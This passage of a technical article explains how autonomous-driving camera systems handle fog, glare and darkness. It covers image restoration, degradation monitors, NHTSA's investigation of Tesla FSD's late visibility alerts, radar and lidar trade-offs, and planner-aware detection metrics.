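The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated in October 2026), the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The others, which could define "appropriate" accuracy and robustness more precisely, are still in preparation.

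## Restoring images and noticing when they are too poor

No team can test a detector in every kind of fog, glare and dirt before release, so a vehicle also needs defences that work on the road. Restoration software tries to repair each image before it reaches the detector. A degradation monitor estimates whether the image is good enough to rely on, and warns the driver or the planner if it isn't.

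### Repairing the image before detection

For fog, the obvious repair is to run the fog formula backwards. Solving it for J, the brightness in clear air, gives

J = (I − A(1 − t)) / t

In the earlier example, a pedestrian's coat and the wall behind it differed by 70 brightness levels in clear air, but by only 3.5 at 150 metres in fog, where t is about 0.05. Dividing by t restores the 70 levels but also multiplies the sensor's noise by 20. Noise of 2 levels becomes noise of 40, so the contrast is 1.75 times the noise both before and after the division.

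People barely notice a difference of 3.5 levels in a bright haze, so they will find the pedestrian much easier to see in the restored picture. A detector calculates with the pixel values and can learn to amplify small differences when it is trained on foggy images, so restoring the image first may not help it.

The software also has to estimate t, usually from a guess at the distance. If it places the pedestrian at 170 metres, the formula gives the coat a brightness below zero, and the software has to set it to black.

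Restoration networks learn from pairs of clear and degraded pictures, often with a penalty for the squared difference between their output and the clear original. The output with the lowest expected penalty is the average of all the originals that could have produced the degraded patch. If one in five of those originals contained a pedestrian with a contrast of 70 levels and the rest showed a bare wall, the average would show a faint pedestrian with a contrast of 14 levels. Generative networks give sharper pictures because they output one plausible original, but in this example that would be the bare wall four times out of five.

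In the drone study by Pouladi and colleagues, restoration more often harmed than helped detectors already trained on fog. Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions*, compared restoration with two kinds of training. They trained some detectors on real BDD100K images from all kinds of weather, and others on images with artificial weather made with physical formulas and image-generating networks. They also tested restoration by cleaning real bad-weather images with separate software before running detection. On new images of real bad weather, training on real weather worked best and cleaning the images worked worst. The test may have disadvantaged restoration, since many of BDD100K's rainy pictures contain no falling rain to remove. But the advantage of real over artificial weather agrees with Mohamed and Huang's fog experiment.

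### Training the restoration and the detector together

The alternative is to use the detector's errors to train the software that alters the image. *Image-Adaptive YOLO for Object Detection in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known early example, IA-YOLO. A small network uses a shrunken copy of the image to predict settings for a few standard filters, such as defogging, white balance, contrast and sharpening. The detector, YOLOv3, then runs on the filtered full-size image. Each filter is a smooth function of its settings, so training can trace errors in the boxes back through the filters and adjust their settings. Training never compares the filtered image with a clear original, so it favours garish colours if they help the detector find a cyclist.

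Engineers had to choose IA-YOLO's filters by hand. *ERUP-YOLO* (Ogino, Shoji and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with two general filters. The first adjusts each pixel's brightness using a curve that the network sets for each image. The second recalculates each pixel from its neighbours, so it can either sharpen or smooth. The same two filters handle fog and darkness, and Ogino and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in both.

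Joint training includes degraded images, which help a detector even without filters, so the fair comparison is with the same detector trained on the same images without the filters. IA-YOLO outperformed that detector, including on real fog. Gupta and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, because they cleaned their images separately. But both joint methods use YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, so it is unclear how much the filters would help a newer model with much broader pre-training.

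Any restoration method returns an image, even when glare has left nothing to restore, and the detector then runs on that image as usual. The system therefore needs a separate check for whether the camera is still useful.

### Why the detector's own confidence is a poor alarm

A detector already gives every box a confidence score, so the simplest monitor would raise an alarm when the scores fall. But objects the detector misses have no box and therefore no score.

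Suppose a detector finds five pedestrians on a clear day, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. In fog, it misses the three farthest and scores the other two 0.85 and 0.75. Its average score rises from 0.64 to 0.80, even though it now misses most of the people. Counting boxes wouldn't reliably show that the image is too poor either, because a clear image of an empty road also produces few boxes.

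Becker and colleagues, in their work on self-aware detection, measured how well such signals separate degraded COCO images from clean ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen degraded image gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen clean one. Chance gives 50% and a perfect monitor 100%. The best confidence-based signal, taken from the three most relevant detections in each image, scored 77.7% at the highest of five severity levels and 52.9% at the lowest.

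Some detectors also predict how uncertain they are about the position of each box. In principle, this uncertainty should grow when the image is poor. In tests by Becker and colleagues, it was a less reliable sign of a poor image than plain confidence. For one version of DETR, a measure of the spread of its boxes scored 45.8 at the lowest severity and 31.5 at the highest, which means the predicted uncertainty was usually lower for badly degraded images than for clean ones.

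### Degradation manifolds, step by step

Becker and colleagues therefore built a monitor that assesses only the condition of the image, without using the boxes. The monitor is a small network attached to an ordinary detector. For YOLOv10, it takes features from six layers, from early ones that respond to fine texture to late ones that respond to whole objects. It condenses these features into a single vector, z, scaled to unit length.

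Training has to make z depend on the damage and not on the scene. The software takes two different clean photographs, perhaps a kitchen and a street, and applies the same random chain of degradations to both, such as blur followed by noise and compression. The network has to give these two images similar vectors and give all others in the batch different ones. For a matched pair A and B, the loss is

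loss = −log [ exp(z_A·z_B / T) / Σ exp(z_A·z_k / T) ]

where k runs over the other images in the batch, including B, and T is a constant that sets how heavily close but wrong matches count. The kitchen and the street have little in common except the damage, so the network can lower the loss only by encoding the damage.

The batch also contains copies of the degraded images that the software has shrunk and enlarged again. These copies show the same scenes with slightly less detail, and the network has to distinguish them from the degraded images they were made from, which forces it to detect small losses of quality.

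After half of the training, the software starts to keep a running average of the vectors for clean images, called the pristine prototype, μ. In use, the warning score of a new image is

S = 1 − z·μ

This is 0 when z points in the same direction as the prototype and 1 when the two are at right angles. The system raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. Engineers decide what share of clean images may cause a false alarm and use clean images to set the threshold to match. They may have to set it again for a different camera.

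The method needs no labelled examples of detector failures. It also leaves the detector unchanged, which is useful because training teaches a detector to ignore blur and noise, whereas the monitor has to respond to them.

The table gives AUROC on COCO images with a mixture of synthetic corruptions, none of them identical to the degradations used in training.

| Monitor | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
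|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation manifold, YOLOv10 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 |
| Plain classifier, clean or degraded | 85.4 | 86.4 | 90.2 |
| ARNIQA image-quality features | 73.6 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
| BRISQUE image-quality score | 74.7 | 79.1 | 82.5 |
| Activation histograms (out-of-distribution) | 64.4 | 77.8 | 86.2 |
| Nearest neighbours (out-of-distribution) | 65.9 | 72.1 | 78.9 |
| Best confidence score | 52.9 | 61.5 | 77.7 |

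The manifold scored highest at every severity level and did about as well with three other detectors. It also worked without retraining on five collections of driving and aerial images, where its lowest score was 82.8. But the plain classifier, which Becker and colleagues trained on the same features and kinds of damage, comes close. Without the shrunken copies, the manifold scored 91.5 at the highest severity, slightly above the classifier's 90.2. Most of the advantage over the other monitors therefore seems to come simply from training on degraded images. BRISQUE, which calculates a quality score from simple pixel statistics and uses no information about the detector, also did far better than confidence on lightly degraded images.

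### Unfamiliar scenes and poor images

The table's out-of-distribution monitors compare an image's features with those of the training images and raise an alarm when the difference is large. They respond to anything unusual, whether or not it makes detection harder, so a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar town can trigger an alarm. They may also miss the blur in a photograph of an ordinary street.

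Some monitors of this kind estimate how probable an image is, given the training set. Becker and colleagues cite earlier findings that such models can assign a higher probability to a degraded image than to a clean one from a new place. One reason is that blur removes detail, which makes an image easier to predict. The model of this type that they tested, a normalising flow, scored about 50 at the lowest severity and at most 74 at the highest.

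A degradation monitor has the opposite weakness, so a vehicle would need both kinds of monitor. The degradation monitor will raise no alarm about a strange object if the image is sharp, as it may be when the object stands in clear light, like the white truck that a Tesla failed to distinguish from the sky.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a more direct approach, in which a monitor learns to predict from the image and the detector's output whether the detector has missed a person, ignoring misses of less important objects. This is much closer to what a driver needs to know, and Zimmermann and colleagues report that the monitor also works on images unlike its training set. But it has to learn from examples of missed people, and there are few of those for the rarest conditions.

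### Where the manifold fails

Real weather is harder to recognise than synthetic damage. The monitor separated clean images from ones with synthetic fog almost perfectly, with scores from 98.7 to 99.2. This is how it did on photographs of real weather, with and without synthetic weather among its training degradations:

| Real images | Without synthetic weather | With synthetic weather |
|---|---|---|
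| Seeing Through Fog, heavy snow | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| Seeing Through Fog, dense fog | 77.4 | 81.5 |
| BDD100K, heavy rain | 65.0 | 88.5 |
| DSERT-RoLL, dense fog | 91.0 | 97.3 |
| DSERT-RoLL, light snow | 51.3 | 81.0 |

Synthetic weather helped in every row, although synthetic fog had not helped Mohamed and Huang's detectors in real fog. A monitor has the easier task because it only has to recognise fog, while a detector has to find a car in it. These scores probably overstate how well the monitor works, because Becker and colleagues removed ambiguous images from the rain tests by hand and left light weather out of their main test. On the road, fog thickens gradually, and a warning would be most useful at the ambiguous stage.

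The monitor is also weak at detecting darkness. On artificially darkened images, it scored between 49 and 51 at the first four levels, no better than chance, and 98.1 at the fifth. It was also close to chance on light splashes on the lens. Some of these misses may be acceptable, because slight darkening may not harm the detector. Across 120 combinations of degradation and severity, the ones that the monitor separated best also tended to reduce mAP most (a rank correlation of 0.85). But darkness hurt pedestrian detection more than any other condition in Mirza and colleagues' tests on real roads, so a team would have to check this case separately.

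The score is also an unreliable measure of how badly an image is damaged. Of 19 types of corruption, only five moved the images steadily farther from the prototype as severity increased. With Gaussian noise, impulse noise and defocus, heavier damage tended to bring the images slightly closer again. These images were still easy to tell from clean ones, so the score could trigger a simple alarm. But if a car slowed down in proportion to the score, it might speed up as the noise got worse.

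Becker and colleagues describe the score as a warning about the image, not a prediction that the detector will fail. The detector may still find every object in a degraded image, or miss a pedestrian in a perfect one.

### Late alarms and needless ones

AUROC, like AP, summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a vehicle has to use a single threshold. Suppose the scores of clean and degraded images follow two bell curves of equal width, and engineers set the threshold so that 1% of clean images trigger an alarm. A monitor with an AUROC of 88.6 would then catch about 27% of the degraded images, and one with 97.1 would catch about 64%.

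Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a camera that records 30 frames per second. It takes 108,000 pictures an hour, so more than 1,000 would trigger a false alarm in clear weather. Drivers would soon ignore the warning or switch it off.

The usual remedy is to wait until many frames in a row agree, which delays the warning. At 108 km/h, a car travels 30 metres a second. A driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 124 metres to stop. If the monitor waits one second before it warns the driver, the car needs about 154 metres. In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, that delay can make the car hit a stationary vehicle it would otherwise have avoided. Glare leaves even less time, because it can blind a camera within a few frames when a car comes over a hill.

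Like waiting, a higher threshold prevents needless alarms in thin haze but delays the alarm when a car drives into thickening fog. The choice between fewer needless alarms and earlier warnings is not purely technical, because it depends on how much attention the driver is paying and on whether an alarm only lights a symbol or also makes the planner brake.

### The investigation of Tesla's driver assistance

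Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, chief executive Elon Musk argued that vision had become so good that radar was adding more noise than signal, and that people also drive with their eyes. At the time of the change, Tesla introduced a degradation monitor and delivered it to existing cars as a software update.

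The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2024 into how Tesla's FSD system as a whole reacted to poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian.

By March 2026, NHTSA had narrowed its investigation to the monitor. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) moved the case to an engineering analysis, a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the agency is examining six more incidents that may be related. In the crashes it had reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert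 until immediately before the impact. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in which the alert was absent or too late and FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024. According to NHTSA, the company began developing its first known correction, an update to the monitor, the next day. When the agency moved the case forward in March 2026, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

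Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Even in those three, an earlier alert doesn't guarantee that the driver would have braked in time. Nine crashes are also too few to estimate how well the update works in general. If the nine were a random sample of such crashes, the true share that the update might have affected could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

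Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes this may have led to under-reporting, so the count of nine is probably a minimum.

### Tesla's account and the July 2026 request

In an April 2025 earnings call, the company announced a more basic solution, "direct photon-counting", which according to NHTSA's summary of the call eliminates the performance loss from glare. The name suggests that the software works with the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image, which could preserve contrast that ordinary image processing discards. It can't recover detail from pixels that glare has saturated, or light that fog scatters away before it reaches the lens.

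NHTSA asked Tesla for evidence on most of these points in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026). It asked which cars have photon counting and whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash. For two versions of the monitor, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, it asked for the threshold, the number of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and how many training images showed fog, glare or dust. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, and how long after that it alerts the driver.

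Several of the agency's questions concern the trade-off between late and needless alarms. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency asks why, and whether Tesla studied how this affected drivers' ability to notice the alert. A quieter alert is a reasonable response to frequent false alarms, but drivers can more easily overlook one that comes late. The agency also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether these changes caused the system to miss more real hazards.

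NHTSA thinks the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that the drivers may not have known that the system was impaired or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. In its request, NHTSA therefore also quotes Tesla's advertising and Musk's public statements, including "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether they are accurate.

The press paid particular attention to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted during the first stage. The agency now wants all the tests and correspondence behind it. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, a Romanian news report, rightly points out that the contents aren't public and that the title alone proves nothing. It might be literal, ironic or about one narrow situation.

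Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. As of early December, no reply, recall or decision to close the case appears to have become public. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the agency typically completes such an analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027.

On 21 November 2026, Tesla announced the first release of FSD version 15. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list better speed handling in bad weather and a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. That figure is for driving in general, so it doesn't show how the car performs in glare or fog. The notes also list less strict monitoring of the driver's attention in the settings for faster driving. Less attentive drivers need earlier alarms, so the timing of the degradation alert now matters more.

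### What the public record leaves open

The documents show that FSD was engaged in these crashes, that visibility was poor, and that alerts came late or not at all, but not why the software lost track of the vehicles ahead. Glare may have erased them from the image, in which case only another sensor or a lower speed could have helped. Or the detector may have missed cars that were still faintly visible, a failure that better training might have been enough to prevent.

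The record doesn't show why the monitor gave no warning either. It may have been unable to detect dust and glare, or Tesla may have set a high threshold to avoid needless alarms. The figures that NHTSA requested in July could show which explanation is right. It is also unclear how many of the drivers would have reacted to an earlier alert.

The nine crashes also can't be converted into a crash rate, because the public documents don't give the distance that cars have driven with FSD in fog, glare or dust. Nor do they give the number of crashes human drivers have in the same conditions. The July request covers monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by weather. The investigation can therefore find a defect in the warning system without showing whether FSD is more or less dangerous than a human driver in poor visibility.

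### What radar and lidar can add

Radar is the obvious remedy for fog. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, several hundred times the size of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through with little loss. Direct sunlight doesn't blind it, and it directly measures the distance and relative speed of a vehicle ahead.

Lidar does less well in fog. Jalopnik writes that the conditions that trouble Tesla's cameras have little effect on radar or lidar, which is too generous to lidar. Its laser light has a wavelength of about a thousandth of a millimetre, shorter than the width of most droplets, so fog scatters it much as it scatters daylight. The light also has to cross the fog twice, so the share that survives is

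t² = exp(−2βd)

In the earlier fog example (β = 0.02 per metre), 14% of a lidar pulse's light survives the round trip to an object 50 metres away and 0.25% survives at 150 metres, compared with 37% and 5% for the light that reaches a camera. Unlike a camera, lidar times each pulse, so it can often separate a car's reflection from light scattered back by nearby droplets. But dense fog also produces false points in front of the car. Lidar is much more useful in darkness than in fog, as Mirza and colleagues' tests showed.

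Radar's main weakness is that it produces a coarse picture. A beam one degree wide covers 2.6 metres at a distance of 150 metres, most of the width of a lane, so a pedestrian beside a parked van may not show up separately. People also reflect radar much more weakly than cars do. Stationary objects are especially difficult because a stopped car can look much like a bridge or a metal sign, and engineers have often programmed radar systems to ignore such echoes so that cars don't brake needlessly. Musk's complaint about noise therefore describes a real difficulty, since the software has to choose which sensor's data to act on when radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't.

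A disagreement between radar and the detector can serve as an alarm. If radar tracks a moving vehicle 80 metres ahead and the detector returns no box there, the system has direct evidence of a miss without having to judge the quality of the image. This check would suit the crashes in which FSD lost a vehicle ahead, since radar detects moving cars best. It would have been less dependable for the pedestrian who died. To estimate how much radar would have helped, investigators would need to know how far each sensor can detect an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for those distances.

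## How detection errors change what a planner does

When a detector misses a car in fog, the danger depends on what the vehicle does next. In most systems, the detector's bounding boxes pass through three more stages before they affect the brakes. A tracker links the boxes from successive images into objects, each with a position and a velocity. A prediction stage estimates where those objects will go over the next few seconds, and the planner then chooses a path and a speed. Each stage can reduce or amplify an error in the boxes.

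### Detection range and speed

The simplest case is a stationary obstacle straight ahead. Suppose a car needs 0.5 seconds to react once the detector has found the obstacle, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. From a speed of v metres per second, it stops within

d = 0.5v + v²/12

metres. Solving for v gives the highest speed that still allows a stop within a distance d:

v = √(9 + 12d) − 3

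If the detector finds obstacles at 120 metres, the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop in time is about 35 m/s (126 km/h). If fog cuts the range to 60 metres, that speed falls to 24 m/s (86 km/h). Halving the range reduces the speed by only about a third because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

A car that stays at 35 m/s in the fog covers 17.5 metres before it starts to brake, leaving 42.5 metres in which to stop. Braking at 6 m/s², it hits the obstacle at √(35² − 2 × 6 × 42.5), or about 27 m/s (96 km/h).

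Fog often comes with a wet road. If the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed at a detection range of 60 metres is 20 metres per second. Detection range also differs between objects. In the same fog, a detector may pick up a van from 100 metres away but a pedestrian from only 40, so the planner has to set the car's speed by the range for pedestrians.

### How tracking bridges short gaps

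*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple, common type of tracker. When a new set of boxes arrives, the tracker moves each known object forward at its last velocity, looks for a box within two metres of the expected position, and corrects its estimate. If it finds no box, it continues to move the object forward, and deletes it after one second without a match.

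Tracking works well when missed detections are isolated. Suppose a detector processes ten images per second and misses a car in 10% of them, independently each time. The tracker loses the car only after about ten misses in a row, and the chance that the detector misses the car in any given ten images is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that fog banks completely hide the car 5% of the time, for several seconds each, and that the detector misses it in 5% of the other images. The average miss rate is still about 10%, but the tracker loses the car in every fog bank. Glare and dirt on the lens have the same effect because they also cause misses in many images in a row.

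Keeping lost objects on the list for longer also has drawbacks. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² just as the detector loses it, after one second it is 3 metres closer and 6 m/s slower than the tracker estimates. False alarms would also stay on the list longer. A tracker can suppress them by waiting for several matching boxes before it reports an object, but waiting an extra 0.3 seconds lowers the safe speed at 60 metres from 24 to about 22.5 m/s.

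Tracking also can't help with an object that the detector hasn't yet found. Much of the danger in fog comes from first detecting objects too late.

Misplaced boxes cause errors in predicted motion. If a box is 0.3 metres too near in one image and 0.3 metres too far in the next, a tenth of a second later, the object's apparent speed is wrong by 6 m/s. The tracker averages over several images to reduce this error, which makes it slower to detect real braking. Even a remaining sideways speed error of 1 m/s adds up to 3 metres over a three-second prediction, enough to shift a cyclist's predicted position from the roadside to the middle of the lane.

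In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) drove a Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars while software degraded its live sensor data. One of the two driving systems they tested had a separate planner and found obstacles by grouping lidar points instead of using an image detector. In the runs it completed, this system kept at least 94% of its nearby vehicle detections on average, but parked vehicles still briefly disappeared and reappeared during the tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues think that this kept the planner from settling on a stable path and contributed to collisions.

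### Why AP is a poor guide to safe driving

AP gives a missed car the same weight wherever it is. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) compares a distant parked car, which may cover only a few pixels, with a car braking hard just in front. Missing either one lowers recall by the same amount. AP also scores each image separately, so ten isolated misses count the same as ten in a row, although a tracker can fill in only the isolated ones.

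The Passat tests show that lost detections can be only weakly related to driving failures. For the lidar system, Lambertenghi and colleagues measured on recorded data how many of the usual detections survived each kind of damage, then compared this with failures on the road. The rank correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.61. One way of thinning out the lidar points removed about a quarter of the detections on average, yet the car completed its route at the highest strength. Impulse noise removed less than 4%, but the car failed at all three strengths. Most settings got only one run, so this contrast could be chance, but the weak correlation is based on all the settings.

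### Comparing the plans

Philion and colleagues proposed using a planner to decide which errors matter. Their score, planning KL-divergence (PKL), is for detectors that return three-dimensional boxes with positions in metres, as most planners require. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will drive, given a map and the objects around it. The network runs once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Each run gives a probability for every position that the car might occupy at several moments over the next few seconds. PKL adds up the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

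PKL = Σ_time Σ_x P(x) · ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) is the probability of position x given the true objects, and Q(x) is its probability given the detected ones. A perfect detector scores 0, and larger values are worse.

For example, suppose the car has only two possible positions, depending on whether it stops at a crossing or drives on. With a pedestrian on the crossing, the network gives stopping a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses the pedestrian, that probability falls to 0.1. PKL is then 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car behind the vehicle, the probabilities stay the same and PKL is 0.

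To test this on real scenes, Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene and varied which five. PKL became much worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast. The nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed, hardly changed. When they ranked a leading detector's results by PKL, the worst scene contained a false box directly in front of the car, which made the planner predict that the car would stop.

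They also showed people pairs of error patterns on which PKL and NDS disagreed, and asked which was more dangerous. People agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. This is evidence that PKL matches intuition, but not that it predicts crashes. Some comments also suggested that participants had misunderstood the task.

### A changed plan and a costly one

A detector error can change the plan a lot without doing much harm. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) gives the example of a false traffic cone that makes a car take a long but harmless detour. Another error might move the path only slightly, but into a real cone. PKL could rate the detour as worse.

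Their score, called TIP after the paper's title, uses the planner's utility function, which assigns a value to each possible action in each situation. Let a* be the best action given the true objects. The advantage of a* over another action a is the difference between their expected utilities. For each alternative, the score measures how far the error reduces that advantage, and it keeps the worst case:

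TIP = min over a of [advantage with detected objects − advantage with true objects]

In one of their examples, a car two metres wide approaches a cone at the left edge of a six-metre road. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10, braking hard −5 and driving past it 0, so driving on has an advantage of 5 over braking. If the detector places the cone in the car's path, the utility of driving on falls to −10 and its advantage falls from 5 to −5, so TIP is −10. If the detector places the cone at the right edge, the position is wrong by five metres but TIP is 0, because the car can still pass.

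TIP can also register an error that leaves the chosen action unchanged. If the detector gives the cone a 40% chance of being in the path, driving on has an expected utility of −4. That is still better than braking, but the advantage has shrunk from 5 to 1, so a slightly larger error would make the car brake unnecessarily.

Li and Yang also tested a missed obstacle in front of a car moving at 14 m/s. With braking limited to 4 m/s², the car needed about 30 metres to stop. Under PKL, misses scored worse the closer the obstacle was. Under TIP, the miss at 30 metres scored worst, because the car would have hit an obstacle at 20 or 25 metres even if the detector had found it. That ranking depends heavily on the utility function, since detecting the obstacle at 20 metres would still have slowed the car to about 9 m/s before impact, which could save a pedestrian's life.

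The best time to stop training a detector depended on which of the three scores was used. NDS tended to rise over all 15 passes through the data, but neither PKL nor TIP improved much after the seventh. Part of the later training may have improved the detection of distant objects that made no difference to the driving.

### Planning-aware AP

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual average precision (AP) calculation but changes the rule for a correct match. Its metric, planning-aware AP (P-AP), ignores objects hidden behind others. It rejects a box whose nearest surface is more than 0.5 metres farther away than the real object's, because the planner may then leave too little room. It more readily accepts a box that is too near by the same amount, since the car then only stops early.

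In one experiment, researchers shifted the true bounding boxes by 0.6 metres, passed the shifted boxes to a planner in a driving simulator, and compared the detection scores with a driving score from 0 to 1.

| Error in the boxes | mAP | P-mAP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0.928 |
| Objects within 20 m, too close | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| Objects within 20 m, too far | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
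| Objects beyond 20 m, too close | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| Objects beyond 20 m, too far | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

For nearby objects, P-mAP (the mean of P-AP over classes) clearly separates the harmful error from the harmless one, while mAP gives both the same score. In the last row, P-mAP drops to 25.0 even though the driving score is nearly as good as with perfect boxes, so P-AP seems to penalise long-range errors far too heavily.

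The choice of score changes which detector looks best. BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, had the highest mAP of the published detectors in the comparison, at 68.4, but its P-mAP was only 26.0. CenterPoint, a lidar detector, had a lower mAP of 56.3 but a higher P-mAP of 36.9.

Tanaka and colleagues also introduced a latency-aware AP, which compares each box with the object's position when the calculation finishes. BEVFormer, a camera detector, took 416 milliseconds per scene, and its score fell from 41.7 to 18.3. A car at 24 m/s travels ten metres in that time. Software that restores images before detection adds to this delay, so a team should include the added time when comparing scores with and without restoration.

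### Errors that score well and still cause collisions

Two simulation studies looked for the detection errors that harm a planner most. Sadeghi and colleagues searched for errors that caused a collision but kept the detection score as high as possible. They found such errors in all five traffic situations they tried, with two different planners. In most cases, the detection score with these errors was higher than 99% of a real detector's scores on a standard driving dataset. Some cases combined very few missed detections with small errors in position and heading at the wrong moment.

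Before the search, the team had tuned the system until, in each situation, 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collision, so the harmful patterns were rare enough for ordinary sampling to miss. Small random changes to these patterns usually removed the collision. The study doesn't show how often such patterns would occur on the road, but a high detection score and 100 collision-free simulations don't rule them out.

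In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) made the errors more realistic by training a model to imitate those of three camera-based detectors, including errors that affect a whole group of objects, such as a row of parked cars. When they gave a planner trained on human driving the model's most likely errors for one detector, the planned path led to a collision in 3.36% of scenes. When they searched for the most harmful errors among plausible ones, the rate rose to 6.20%. The errors that caused collisions were no larger overall than the detector's own.

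The planner was simple, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths without reacting, so these rates don't predict crashes. But the increase again shows that the planner's behavior depends heavily on which errors occur together, not only on their average size.

### The choice of planner

A planner-based score depends on how good the planner is. If a planner ignored cyclists, its plans would be the same with or without them, so a detector that missed every cyclist could still get a perfect PKL score. Philion and colleagues' network was trained on recorded traffic in Boston and Singapore, and the position it rated most likely was on average 1.27 metres from where the car actually went. In a rare emergency, its plans may be a much worse guide to which objects matter.

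Li and Yang acknowledge that scores depend on the planner. They advise teams to verify the planner thoroughly first, and to compare only scores from the same planner. This makes public rankings difficult, since manufacturers rarely share their planners. A team also has to repeat the evaluation when it changes its planner, even if the detector stays the same.

AP avoids this problem only by giving every object the same weight, which a planner should not do. For a vehicle with a known planner, a planner-based score is more relevant. Recall by class and distance is still worth reporting beside it, because low recall for nearby pedestrians is a warning sign with any planner.

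### Driving models without a separate detector

An end-to-end driving model is a single trained system that turns camera images into a path or a steering angle. Some of these models still predict bounding boxes as an intermediate step, but training adjusts all the parts together. The simplest models don't predict boxes.

The second system in Lambertenghi and colleagues' Passat was a small, simple network that turned images from a front camera into steering commands. Its steering errors on recorded images correlated only moderately with its failures on the road (a rank correlation of 0.56). On the recorded images, JPEG compression caused less than half as much steering error as artificial raindrops. On the road, however, the car oversteered off its path at the three highest levels of compression but completed the route with the heaviest artificial raindrops.

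But the same model failed in all three runs with real raindrops, although the route was longer. The team then fine-tuned the model on its original images plus one degraded copy of each, with the damage drawn from about 40 synthetic kinds. They drove both versions three times in each condition.

| Real condition | Original model, runs completed | Fine-tuned model, runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
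| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

This is much better than the result of Mohamed and Huang, whose detectors gained nothing in real fog from training on synthetic fog. One likely reason is the broad mixture of image damage used in training, which fits the finding by Mintun and colleagues that varied alterations carry over best. Another is that the Passat's camera and street were the same in training and testing, so only the conditions were new to the model. Twelve runs in bad conditions without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, and all of them took place on one street at 20 km/h.

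Most other tests of end-to-end models are open-loop. The model plans a path from recorded images, but the recorded car doesn't follow it, so one bad decision can't lead to another. *GraphWorld* (2026) reports such a test, in which paths planned by an earlier model, SparseDrive, would have led to collisions in 0.30% of cases in simulated snow, 0.31% in rain and 0.36% in fog. The paper's own model had rates of 0.16 to 0.17% in these conditions, about twice its clear-weather rate of 0.08%.

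Some methods adapt the model while it is in use. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested this on six models. In the heaviest synthetic fog, adaptation recovered 57.6% of the lost path accuracy but only 23.3% of the lost collision safety. In snow, it recovered 26.0% and 19.9%. A planned path can therefore move much closer to a human driver's on average and still hit most of the same obstacles.

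### Vision-language models and missing images

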